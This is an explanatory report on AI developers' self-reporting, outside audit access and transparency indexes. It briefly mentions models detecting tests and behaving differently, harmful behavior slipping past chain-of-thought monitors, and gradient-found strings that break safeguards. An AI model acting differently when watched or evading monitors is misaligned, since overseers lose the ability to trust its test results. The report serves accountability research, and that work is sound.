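# Self-reporting by AI developers and independent audit access: what voluntary disclosure has achieved

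## What are self-reporting and audit access?

In AI governance, self-reporting means that a developer, a company that trains and releases AI models, publishes its own account of those models and its safety work. Audit access is the access a developer gives outsiders to its models, documents, data or staff so that they can check that account. Both practices began as voluntary, and legal requirements are recent and exist in only a few places.

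The most common self-report is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model and that gives test results, known risks and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they argue in detail, with evidence, how much danger their models pose. Outside evaluators, who work for nonprofits, government institutes, universities or consultancies, check such documents. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do when they work on their own.

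Outside evaluators are meant to address a problem that Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained about at a workshop in October 2024: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Ruth Appel described the workshop on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog. Publishing everything would not solve this problem, because some of the evidence would help an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic (2026) gives that reason in *An update on independent evaluators* for showing evaluators material it withholds from the public. A redaction is anything removed from a report before the public sees it.

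Three questions about a disclosure are easily confused: whether the company made it, whether it was true, and whether making it changed what the company did. A developer can publish a detailed figure that is false, or publish a true one without changing what it does.

### One claim, followed through

A hypothetical developer writes in its system card, "our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon". The developer makes the claim, produces evidence for it, lets an outsider check it, and corrects it if it was wrong. Any of these steps can fail.

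The word "cannot" makes the claim ambiguous. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or it may answer and have a separate filter block the answer. If only a filter blocks the answers, a reader who thinks the model lacks the knowledge won't expect it to answer once somebody removes the filter. It is also unclear which model the claim covers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers run many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and that a new tool or a looser filter can change a product's behavior even if the underlying model stays the same. So a claim may be right about the flagship product but misleading about the company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large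 Language Models*, advises evaluators to define the "measurement construct", the specific ability being tested, in advance and to list what the test leaves out. A careful developer would therefore make a more specific claim that somebody could refute, such as "version 4, with its filters off, scores below our panel of biologists' average of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting".

As evidence, the developer puts 200 questions to version 4, which scores 41%. A fixed set of tasks like this is called a benchmark, and the software that sets the model's tools, memory, number of attempts and budget during the test is called the harness. The questions may measure general microbiology and miss the practical skill that weapon-making needs, in which case the test lacks construct validity. Or the developer may have got less out of the model than it can do. The International Network calls drawing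 out a model's abilities capability elicitation, and warns that poor elicitation understates an ability, while elicitation that fits the test too closely distorts the measurement. A company has a strong incentive to draw out the best performance when it wants to boast of a coding score, but not when it wants to show that its model cannot do something, because a weak test then gives the result it wants.

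Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a concern evaluators raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). And the developer decides which test runs to publish.

An outside evaluator may check a developer's measurement by repeating it (an independent replication), trying other methods, or reading the developer's reasoning. Faithfully repeating a flawed test will give the same flawed result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, worry most about false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists but nobody detects it. They argue that more access, information and time would make these rarer. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that the developer can influence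 when they test, what they test and what they publish. Two voluntary standards are intended to make some of this more transparent. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators and includes questions about their conflicts of interest. STREAM, described in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), covers what a company should share to show that its own tests were rigorous, and has so far focused on chemical and biological weapons.

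Suppose the evaluator, with better prompts, gets 67% rather than the developer's 41%. The claim is false, and the developer ought to correct the system card, date the change, and reconsider any decisions it based on the 41%. There is often no settled answer about whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that software security has rules about who should hear of a flaw and when, whereas with AI he more or less wrote a paper and posted it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure that includes an adjudication process. A claim that was accurate when published can also go out of date if the developer updates the product without revising the claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions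 no longer apply.

### Evaluation, review and audit

People use "audit" for nearly anything an outsider does to a model, but the term covers distinct activities. One is evaluation, which measures the model and produces a score such as 41% or 67%.

A reviewer of a developer's argument starts from the written case and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, a model's score below the biologists' average may not show that the model gives a novice no help, because a novice with a mediocre adviser may still be better off than a novice alone. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports in this way. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses the report's major claims along three dimensions, the first of which is whether the report supplies adequate information.

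An audit against a standard checks whether a company followed existing written rules, which may come from a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. For example, an auditor might check whether the developer ran the biology test its policy requires before release, and whether the person with authority to stop the release saw the result. A company with a dangerous model can still pass if the standard is poor.

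Brundage and colleagues use a stricter definition of frontier AI auditing. An auditor must verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. They grade such audits by four assurance levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, relies heavily on what the company provides, and can catch some mistakes. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deliberate deception, which nobody yet has the technical means to do. Even their own use of the term is not fully consistent. They write that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025, but in the same chapter they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

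### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, names three purposes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own work, and the Forum divides it into three kinds. In replication testing, the assessor re-runs the developer's evaluations, which can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the wording of a prompt. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Forum concedes are often hard to get. Methodology review examines the design of a test without running it. A reviewer may notice that the 200 questions test the wrong thing, but will miss a fault that appears only when the test runs. Holistic review, the Forum's name for reviewing a developer's argument, traces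 the reasoning from results to safety conclusion. It catches circular arguments and cases where a developer treats a failure to find danger as proof of safety, but it relies on documents that describe the system as the developer intended it.

To check robustness, the assessor uses its own methods instead of the developer's tests, or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. If different methods lead to the same conclusion, confidence in it rises. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and the Forum admits that even expert teams may miss a new type of attack.

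Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says this has less to do with evaluating claims. A biologist who helps write the 200 questions improves the evidence without checking any of the developer's claims, so readers learn little from a system card's mention of outside experts unless it also describes what they did. The Forum also leaves broader auditing and regulatory compliance out of its report, and its members are the companies under assessment, so the list is best read as an account of what outsiders can do for a developer.

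### How deep the evaluator can look

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four categories.

With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. This lets the evaluator test whether some input makes the model help with a dangerous request. Finding one disproves the claim that the model cannot be made to help, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose the evaluator sends 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If the model's true rate of compliance is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1%. The result is therefore compatible with roughly one harmful answer in every hundred requests, and even that estimate assumes that attackers will make requests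 similar to the evaluator's.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The evaluator can then see how close the model came to complying. Two refusals may read identically even though the probability of a helpful opening was one in ten for the first and one in a billion for the second. Evaluators can use these probabilities to guide their attacks and, as Charnock and colleagues note, to get less noisy measurements.

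White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), and the freedom to fine-tune it, or train it further. The evaluator can then test whether the ability is absent or only suppressed. If the model begins to answer after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, too few to teach it any biology, the knowledge was already there. Gradients also help the evaluator find strings that look like gibberish but break a safeguard, and that no human tester would think to type. Casper and colleagues are less confident about reading a model's knowledge directly from its internals, because the methods are imperfect and thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem.

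Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results, and it can include help from the developer's staff. An evaluator can then ask how the developer arrived at its claim and what else it knew, such as whether the 200 questions had leaked into the training data or whether there was another, unpublished run at 58%. An evaluator with only the weights could not determine this. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

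Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model, though, rather than a higher level of it. An auditor with only the documents cannot test the model, and one with only the weights cannot study how the developer made its decisions. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, and combine the first two into three overall levels. They hope this will help define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not specify.

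Developers reasonably fear that audit access will leak model weights or trade secrets. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, contracts like those that bind financial auditors, and interfaces that let evaluators run any analysis but copy nothing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to run plain queries, because these yield concrete evidence about the particular system and show how it would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since queries are excellent for showing that a model can do something but poor for showing that it cannot. Their results also apply to the public product only while the evaluator and the public use the same configuration.

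### The main schemes since 2023

Governments, universities and developers have all set up reporting schemes. Many rely on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law specifically enforces, although a false statement may still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors. In a transparency index, by contrast, researchers rate developers on a fixed list of indicators. Each indicator is a published criterion with a rule for deciding whether a disclosure meets it.

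The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for developers to engage an outside auditor or evaluator, but it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, from ABP Live, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that creates no new regulatory regime. Anthropic has gone further on its own initiative. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and now has embedded evaluators there, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from Reuters, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions.

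| Scheme and start | Who asks | What developers report | Who checks | What follows from a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards, 2023 onward | The developer itself, at first | Test results, risks and safeguards for a new model | The developer, sometimes with invited evaluators | No fixed penalty; damage to reputation |
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | US government | Safety testing; models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | No common checker | No penalty in the scheme |
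| Foundation Model Transparency Index, October 2023 | University researchers | Information on a fixed list of indicators | The researchers, who score the disclosures | A lower score, if they notice |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Policies for managing severe risks | No common checker | No penalty in the scheme |
| G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework, February 2025 | G7 governments, through the OECD | Answers to a common questionnaire | No outside audit; the OECD publishes the answers | No penalty in the scheme |
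| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | European Commission | Model documentation; risk assessments for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act allows fines for misleading the regulator |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 | Anthropic | Its argument about the danger its models pose | METR, later others as well | Public criticism from the reviewer |
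| California's SB 53, January 2026 | State legislature | Safety policy, reports on new models, serious incidents | State authorities; no compulsory outside audit | Civil penalties |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | US president | Findings on internal controls, to a committee of the company's board | An internal team and an outside evaluator | No penalty in the scheme |

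## How do transparency indexes score what companies report about themselves?

Transparency indexes measure whether a company disclosed something, but mostly not whether the disclosure was true or changed what the company did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has scored AI developers this way since October 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which people build other products.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition.

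The team first writes 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release. Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer.

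The team then invites companies to report on their flagship models. A company that accepts has four weeks to answer all 100 indicators and can ask for up to two more weeks. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed. The researchers thought six of the others were too important to leave out, so they wrote reports for those companies themselves, using the companies' websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8 that the researchers had found, but people decided all the scores.

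Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. That rate is good, but less impressive than it sounds. Because most scores were zeros, two people awarding points at random at the same average rate would still agree more than half the time.

Next, each company sees its draft scores and has a week to make a first response, which often leads to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Nearly a quarter of the final average of about 41 came from this stage, so a company's score depends partly on how much staff time it will spend disputing its draft scores. Finally, the team publishes every report with its scores and the reasons for them.

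### One indicator, scored

OpenAI's 2025 entry, for its o3 model, shows how strict the scorers are. To earn the point for the first indicator, a developer must say which of seven methods it uses to acquire training data: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from its own products, licensing data, having people create it, generating it with other models, or some other method.

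The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) takes its answer on data acquisition from OpenAI's system card. There, OpenAI states that the training data included information publicly available on the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The scorers gave this answer 0 because "the exact data acquisition methods used are unclearly stated."

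They didn't elaborate, but comparing the answer with the seven methods reveals gaps. A partnership may or may not involve a license. OpenAI also doesn't mention data generated by other models, so a reader can't tell whether it used none or left it out. The researchers' example of a good answer includes the methods a developer doesn't use. Its imaginary developer says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates more with models, and that it uses no data created by people and none from its other products.

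OpenAI earned the point for the third indicator by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. This was its only point from the first 29 indicators.

A developer can sometimes earn a point by explaining why it hasn't provided the information. It gets the point on payments for licensed data if it says its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point on the pay and conditions of data workers if it says it doesn't know them. Wan and colleagues introduced some of this leniency in 2025, after companies explained that suppliers held part of the information.

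### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources that the researchers searched | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by all 14 companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies; the researchers wrote 6 | New 100, of which 9 unchanged, 36 adapted and 55 new | 41 | 95 |

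(The 2025 average is 40.69, which appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 in the team's online summary.)

The change of method explains much of the rise in scores in 2024. In the first edition, companies could score only for information they had already published, but in the second they could also score for new information published in their reports. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and it accounted for about half of all points for AI21, Writer and Aleph Alpha. Several companies merely clarified that they used no human labor to create training data, but several others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Because they did so after the researchers asked, this is decent evidence that an index can cause disclosure.

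For 2025 the team made many indicators harder to satisfy. Under the old rules a company earned a point for clearly describing several of its model's abilities, but Wan and colleagues came to think that descriptions like "text generation" were not useful. The company must now list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stages of development. To claim that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, it must publish the code and the prompts. The team relaxed other indicators. For example, it now asks for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

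IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 scored 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 46 and 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, with an average score of 15%. Average scores were also low for disclosing how much people use their models and for what (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects after release (29%). IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into building a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

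The results on testing matter more to anyone checking a safety claim. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but by the index's criteria only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results along with the model. Only IBM gave outsiders enough information to reproduce its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out the kind of leak that would spoil the hypothetical biology test in the previous section.

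### How much did transparency really fall?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The researchers had changed the indicators, and the group of companies they scored was also different, with nine appearing in both editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
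| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | Company |

Some of these figures come from adding or subtracting the changes that Wan and colleagues report. AI21's 2024 score is a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's online summary, reports only that the company's score fell by less than 10 points.

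The average score fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but only about a third of that fall, 5 or 6 points, came from lower scores among the nine companies included in both years. Their average dropped from about 55 to 49. The departure of five companies that had scored above average in 2024 accounts for about 3 points, and the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5, accounts for another 8 or 9.

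The results look worse for the six companies that the team scored in every edition. They averaged 36 in 2023, about 53 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. All six scores fell between 2024 and 2025, by about 10 points on average. This group excludes IBM and Writer, the only two companies whose scores rose. In contrast, the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 lost only 1 or 2 points on average, because IBM's gain of 31 offset Meta's loss of 29. With so few companies, the average change depends largely on which ones are included.

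The published scores don't show how much of the remaining fall is due to harder indicators, because the team didn't rescore the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules. The falls for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 are small enough that stricter rules could explain them entirely, but I don't think that is plausible for the larger falls.

Wan and colleagues found several questions that companies answered in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped giving the number of chips it trained on, though it still gave the type. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Mistral entered an open-weight model, which anyone can download, in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Even AI21, which ranked near the top, stopped giving the size of its training data.

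In most of these cases, the company released a new model and said less about it, rather than withdrawing information it had already published. The effect is much the same for someone who wants to know about the newest models.

### Do reports make companies open, or do open companies report?

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, while companies with reports written by the researchers scored 25. Some gap is inevitable because a company knows things that no outsider can find. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. For one of these indicators, a company has to provide an organization chart of the teams that build the model, which few companies would publish unprompted.

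However, secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. The researchers could find these without the company's help, so writing a report should not by itself have raised a company's score. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others.

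That is a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 across all 100 indicators, so open companies do seem to choose to report, and reporting then seems to raise their scores further. I wouldn't rely much on the exact proportions, because all 13 companies earned the points for terms of use and for a log of changes to the model, so the comparison rests on only four indicators. One of those four is whether the company releases its model's weights, which is as much a decision about business strategy as about openness.

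Anthropic's 2025 score is some evidence that the report itself is not what matters. The company did not write a report that year, but it engaged extensively with the researchers over their draft and scored 46, higher than four of the seven companies that did write reports.

According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy. Microsoft got no score as a result, but xAI, which also sent no report, got 14. A company that expects a low score may therefore do best to decline and hope that the researchers don't write about it anyway. The industry average may also be too high, because it leaves out most of the companies that refused.

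Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including xAI, which signed only part of it, averaged 45, about 11 points more than those that didn't. Without IBM, the signatories lead by only about 4 points. The EU also published the Code in July 2025, and the team was scoring models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code affected how much companies disclosed. (One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code.)

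The type of customer a company serves is a better guide to its score. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, perhaps because businesses that build products on a model ask harder questions about it than consumers do.

### Other ways to score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relies on expert judgment instead of yes-or-no indicators. For its AI Safety Index, the institute gathers public evidence, sends each company a survey, and asks a panel of outside experts to give each company a letter grade. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The experts consider how well companies manage risk as well as what they disclose, so a company can publish a thorough safety plan and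 still get a bad grade because the plan is poor. Judging quality comes closer to what most readers want to know, but reasonable experts can disagree about the same plan, and there is no published rule for deciding which of them is right. Much of the evidence also consists of the companies' own statements, including their survey answers.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Their software searches for a model's public documentation, and three language models then decide by majority vote whether its coverage of each subject is detailed, mentioned or absent. It scored 50 models for less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks together make up 45% of the total score.

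Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, while the Stanford-led team gave it 14 out of 100. The extra weight on safety can't explain the gap. The Stanford-led team gave xAI zero for disclosure of risks and of the safeguards built into its model, so more weight on those subjects would have lowered its score. The two teams may have looked at different documents, since the Stanford-led team assessed Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues had more recent documentation for Grok 4.1. The language models may also have scored more leniently. Wan and colleagues found that their own AI agent sometimes returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and noticing this took an expert. I suspect both explanations are partly right. A statement that a developer is "80% transparent" means very little unless the reader knows who set the criteria and who applied them.

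An index can also cover one subject in depth. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked at what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor (a person or another program) can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five things:

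- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design;
- how readable the reasoning is;
- how well it reflects what the model actually computed;
- how much harmful behavior gets past the monitor;
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

They read each developer's latest system cards and its research from the year to mid-October 2026, and marked each item as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or not reported. All three developers got full marks on the last item and partial marks on the other four. A partial mark typically means the developer covered only one method or type of task, gave a summary without the data, or put the result in a research paper where readers of the system card would miss it.

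Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible to report, because each item has been reported by at least one developer. That seems a little generous, since no developer got full marks on four of the five items. The evidence shows only that developers can report part of each item, and the missing parts may be the difficult ones. Full marks don't make the companies comparable either, because each developer measures the benefit of reading the reasoning on different tasks and under different conditions.

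Davies and Bearman chose their five items from 21 candidates, which they rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative each would be and how easily an outsider could verify it. For the original version, one author assigned the ratings and the other reviewed them. They then asked about ten researchers, some of them at leading AI companies, whether the top-scoring items looked reasonable. Nobody rated the candidates independently, and the scale defines only 1 and 5, so the authors had to judge the difference between a 3 and a 4 themselves. They acknowledge that the precise rankings of the candidates are "indicative rather than definitive". They also give no rate of agreement between scorers for the companies' marks, whereas the Stanford-led team publishes one.

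### Does an index reward documents or conduct?

A company can raise its score by writing better reports without improving anything else. The Stanford-led team checks each answer against a criterion, but it doesn't inspect the training data or the electricity bills. It deliberately relies on companies' official statements rather than on journalists or other outsiders, so a precise but false answer would earn the same point as a precise, true one. A company that discloses that it pays its data workers badly can also earn a point that a company that pays well but doesn't disclose it would miss.

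Companies appear to write for the scorers. In 2025 the team supplied example answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copied their format. It is unclear how much this matters, since IBM did publish the information, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million, and a common format makes companies easier to compare. The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team declares and says did not affect the results.

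The objection holds for most of the points, which companies earn by disclosing information, but not for all of them. A company can't get the point for a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find flaws, without running one, or the point for open weights without releasing them.

Wan and colleagues say that an index can shape companies as well as measure them, and cite the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 as evidence. After the 2024 edition, some companies also set up internal processes for preparing their reports. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures to protect their models' weights from theft, partly because the researchers had asked. An earlier review of companies' White House pledges had found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing on such measures, but the two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. These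 examples show improvements in disclosure or in preparing for it. Wan and colleagues don't show that any company trained, tested or released a model differently because of its score.

Davies and Bearman respond to the objection more directly. They concede that a developer could report that its models' reasoning is becoming less trustworthy and do nothing about it. But they argue that disclosure would at least let other people respond, and that a developer that expects to publish its numbers has more reason to avoid bad ones. Disclosure may also reassure a developer that its competitors bear the same burdens.

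The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a good test of this argument. OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Journalists and US Senator Chris Van Hollen took notice, so disclosure let outsiders respond, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. I think that is the right conclusion from a single case, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if it had expected to keep the result private.

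Davies and Bearman also worry that developers will improve the number without improving what it measures. To make this harder, they specify what a developer should disclose but let it choose the test. They also ask for several related measures, so that a company that makes one look good and neglects another will look inconsistent. But a developer can then choose a flattering test, and Davies and Bearman say nobody can properly compare the three companies now because there are no common tests. They suggest that embedded evaluators, or another independent body with more access than the public, should repeat the exercise.

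## Have AI companies kept the reporting promises they made to governments?

Since 2023, leading AI developers have made four sets of promises to governments. Outsiders can fairly hold the companies to these promises, whereas transparency indexes rate them on criteria they never agreed to meet. Most of the large developers have published the documents they promised, though some were late and several signatories published nothing. It is much harder to tell whether they kept their other promises, because the first three schemes assigned nobody to check.

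### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behavior by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and support research on problems such as climate change and cancer.

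Two of the eight White House commitments concern reporting. In the sixth, companies promised to report publicly on what a model can do, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its effects on society and the results of safety tests. In the second, they promised to work toward telling governments and one another about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The White House created no mechanism to check whether companies kept either commitment.

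Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The text of the commitments was three pages long and contained no test of whether a company had done enough. The researchers split it into 30 short extracts, between two and seven for each commitment, and made each extract an indicator worth one point. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", which became four indicators. They counted a trust and safety team as empowered if the company publicly identified it and company documents showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

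Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, a lower rate than the scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index reached. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, so the scores partly reflect one team's reading of what the companies had promised.

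The average score was 52% according to the published abstract, or 53.3% according to the results section. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores reflect which companies signed first more than any effect of signing.

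The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%. There were three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a program to detect insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points out of three, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat program. (The results section has an average of 22.9%, which can't be right, because five companies with at most two points each can't lift the average of 16 above 21%.)

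### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only the sixth commitment required companies to tell the public anything.

If ten of the 16 companies restrict access to their weights but only three mention it publicly, the average on that indicator is 19%. The average is the same if only three companies restrict access and all three mention it. Six companies would have broken the promise in the first case and 13 in the second, but even careful scoring of public documents can't distinguish the two cases.

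Companies also have a decent reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defenses could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. That seems right for disclosing that a company has an insider-threat program, though such a disclosure doesn't show how well the company protects its model weights.

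Some companies may also have scored zero because a commitment hardly applied to them. Several signatories largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues think the commitment on weights made little sense for them. On labeling AI-generated content, however, companies could earn points for requirements that didn't apply. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon the point for watermarking audio because its Nova models don't produce audio. Many companies earned points this way, which helps explain the average of 92% on that commitment. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make audio or visual models.

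A point also does not prove that a company kept its promise well. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

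Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programs excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He also complained that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outsiders. OpenAI may have changed its program, or Wang and colleagues may have read the promise more generously than Stein-Perlman did, since its wording is loose enough to allow both readings.

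The sixth commitment avoids the main problem because it is a promise to report publicly, so a company that doesn't publish has not kept it. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market them, and all but Apple listed unsuitable uses. Reporting was less consistent on less flattering subjects. Amazon earned six of the seven points for public reporting, missing the other because it described its red-teaming without giving the results. OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, earned five, missing the points for limitations and suitable uses, and Adobe earned three.

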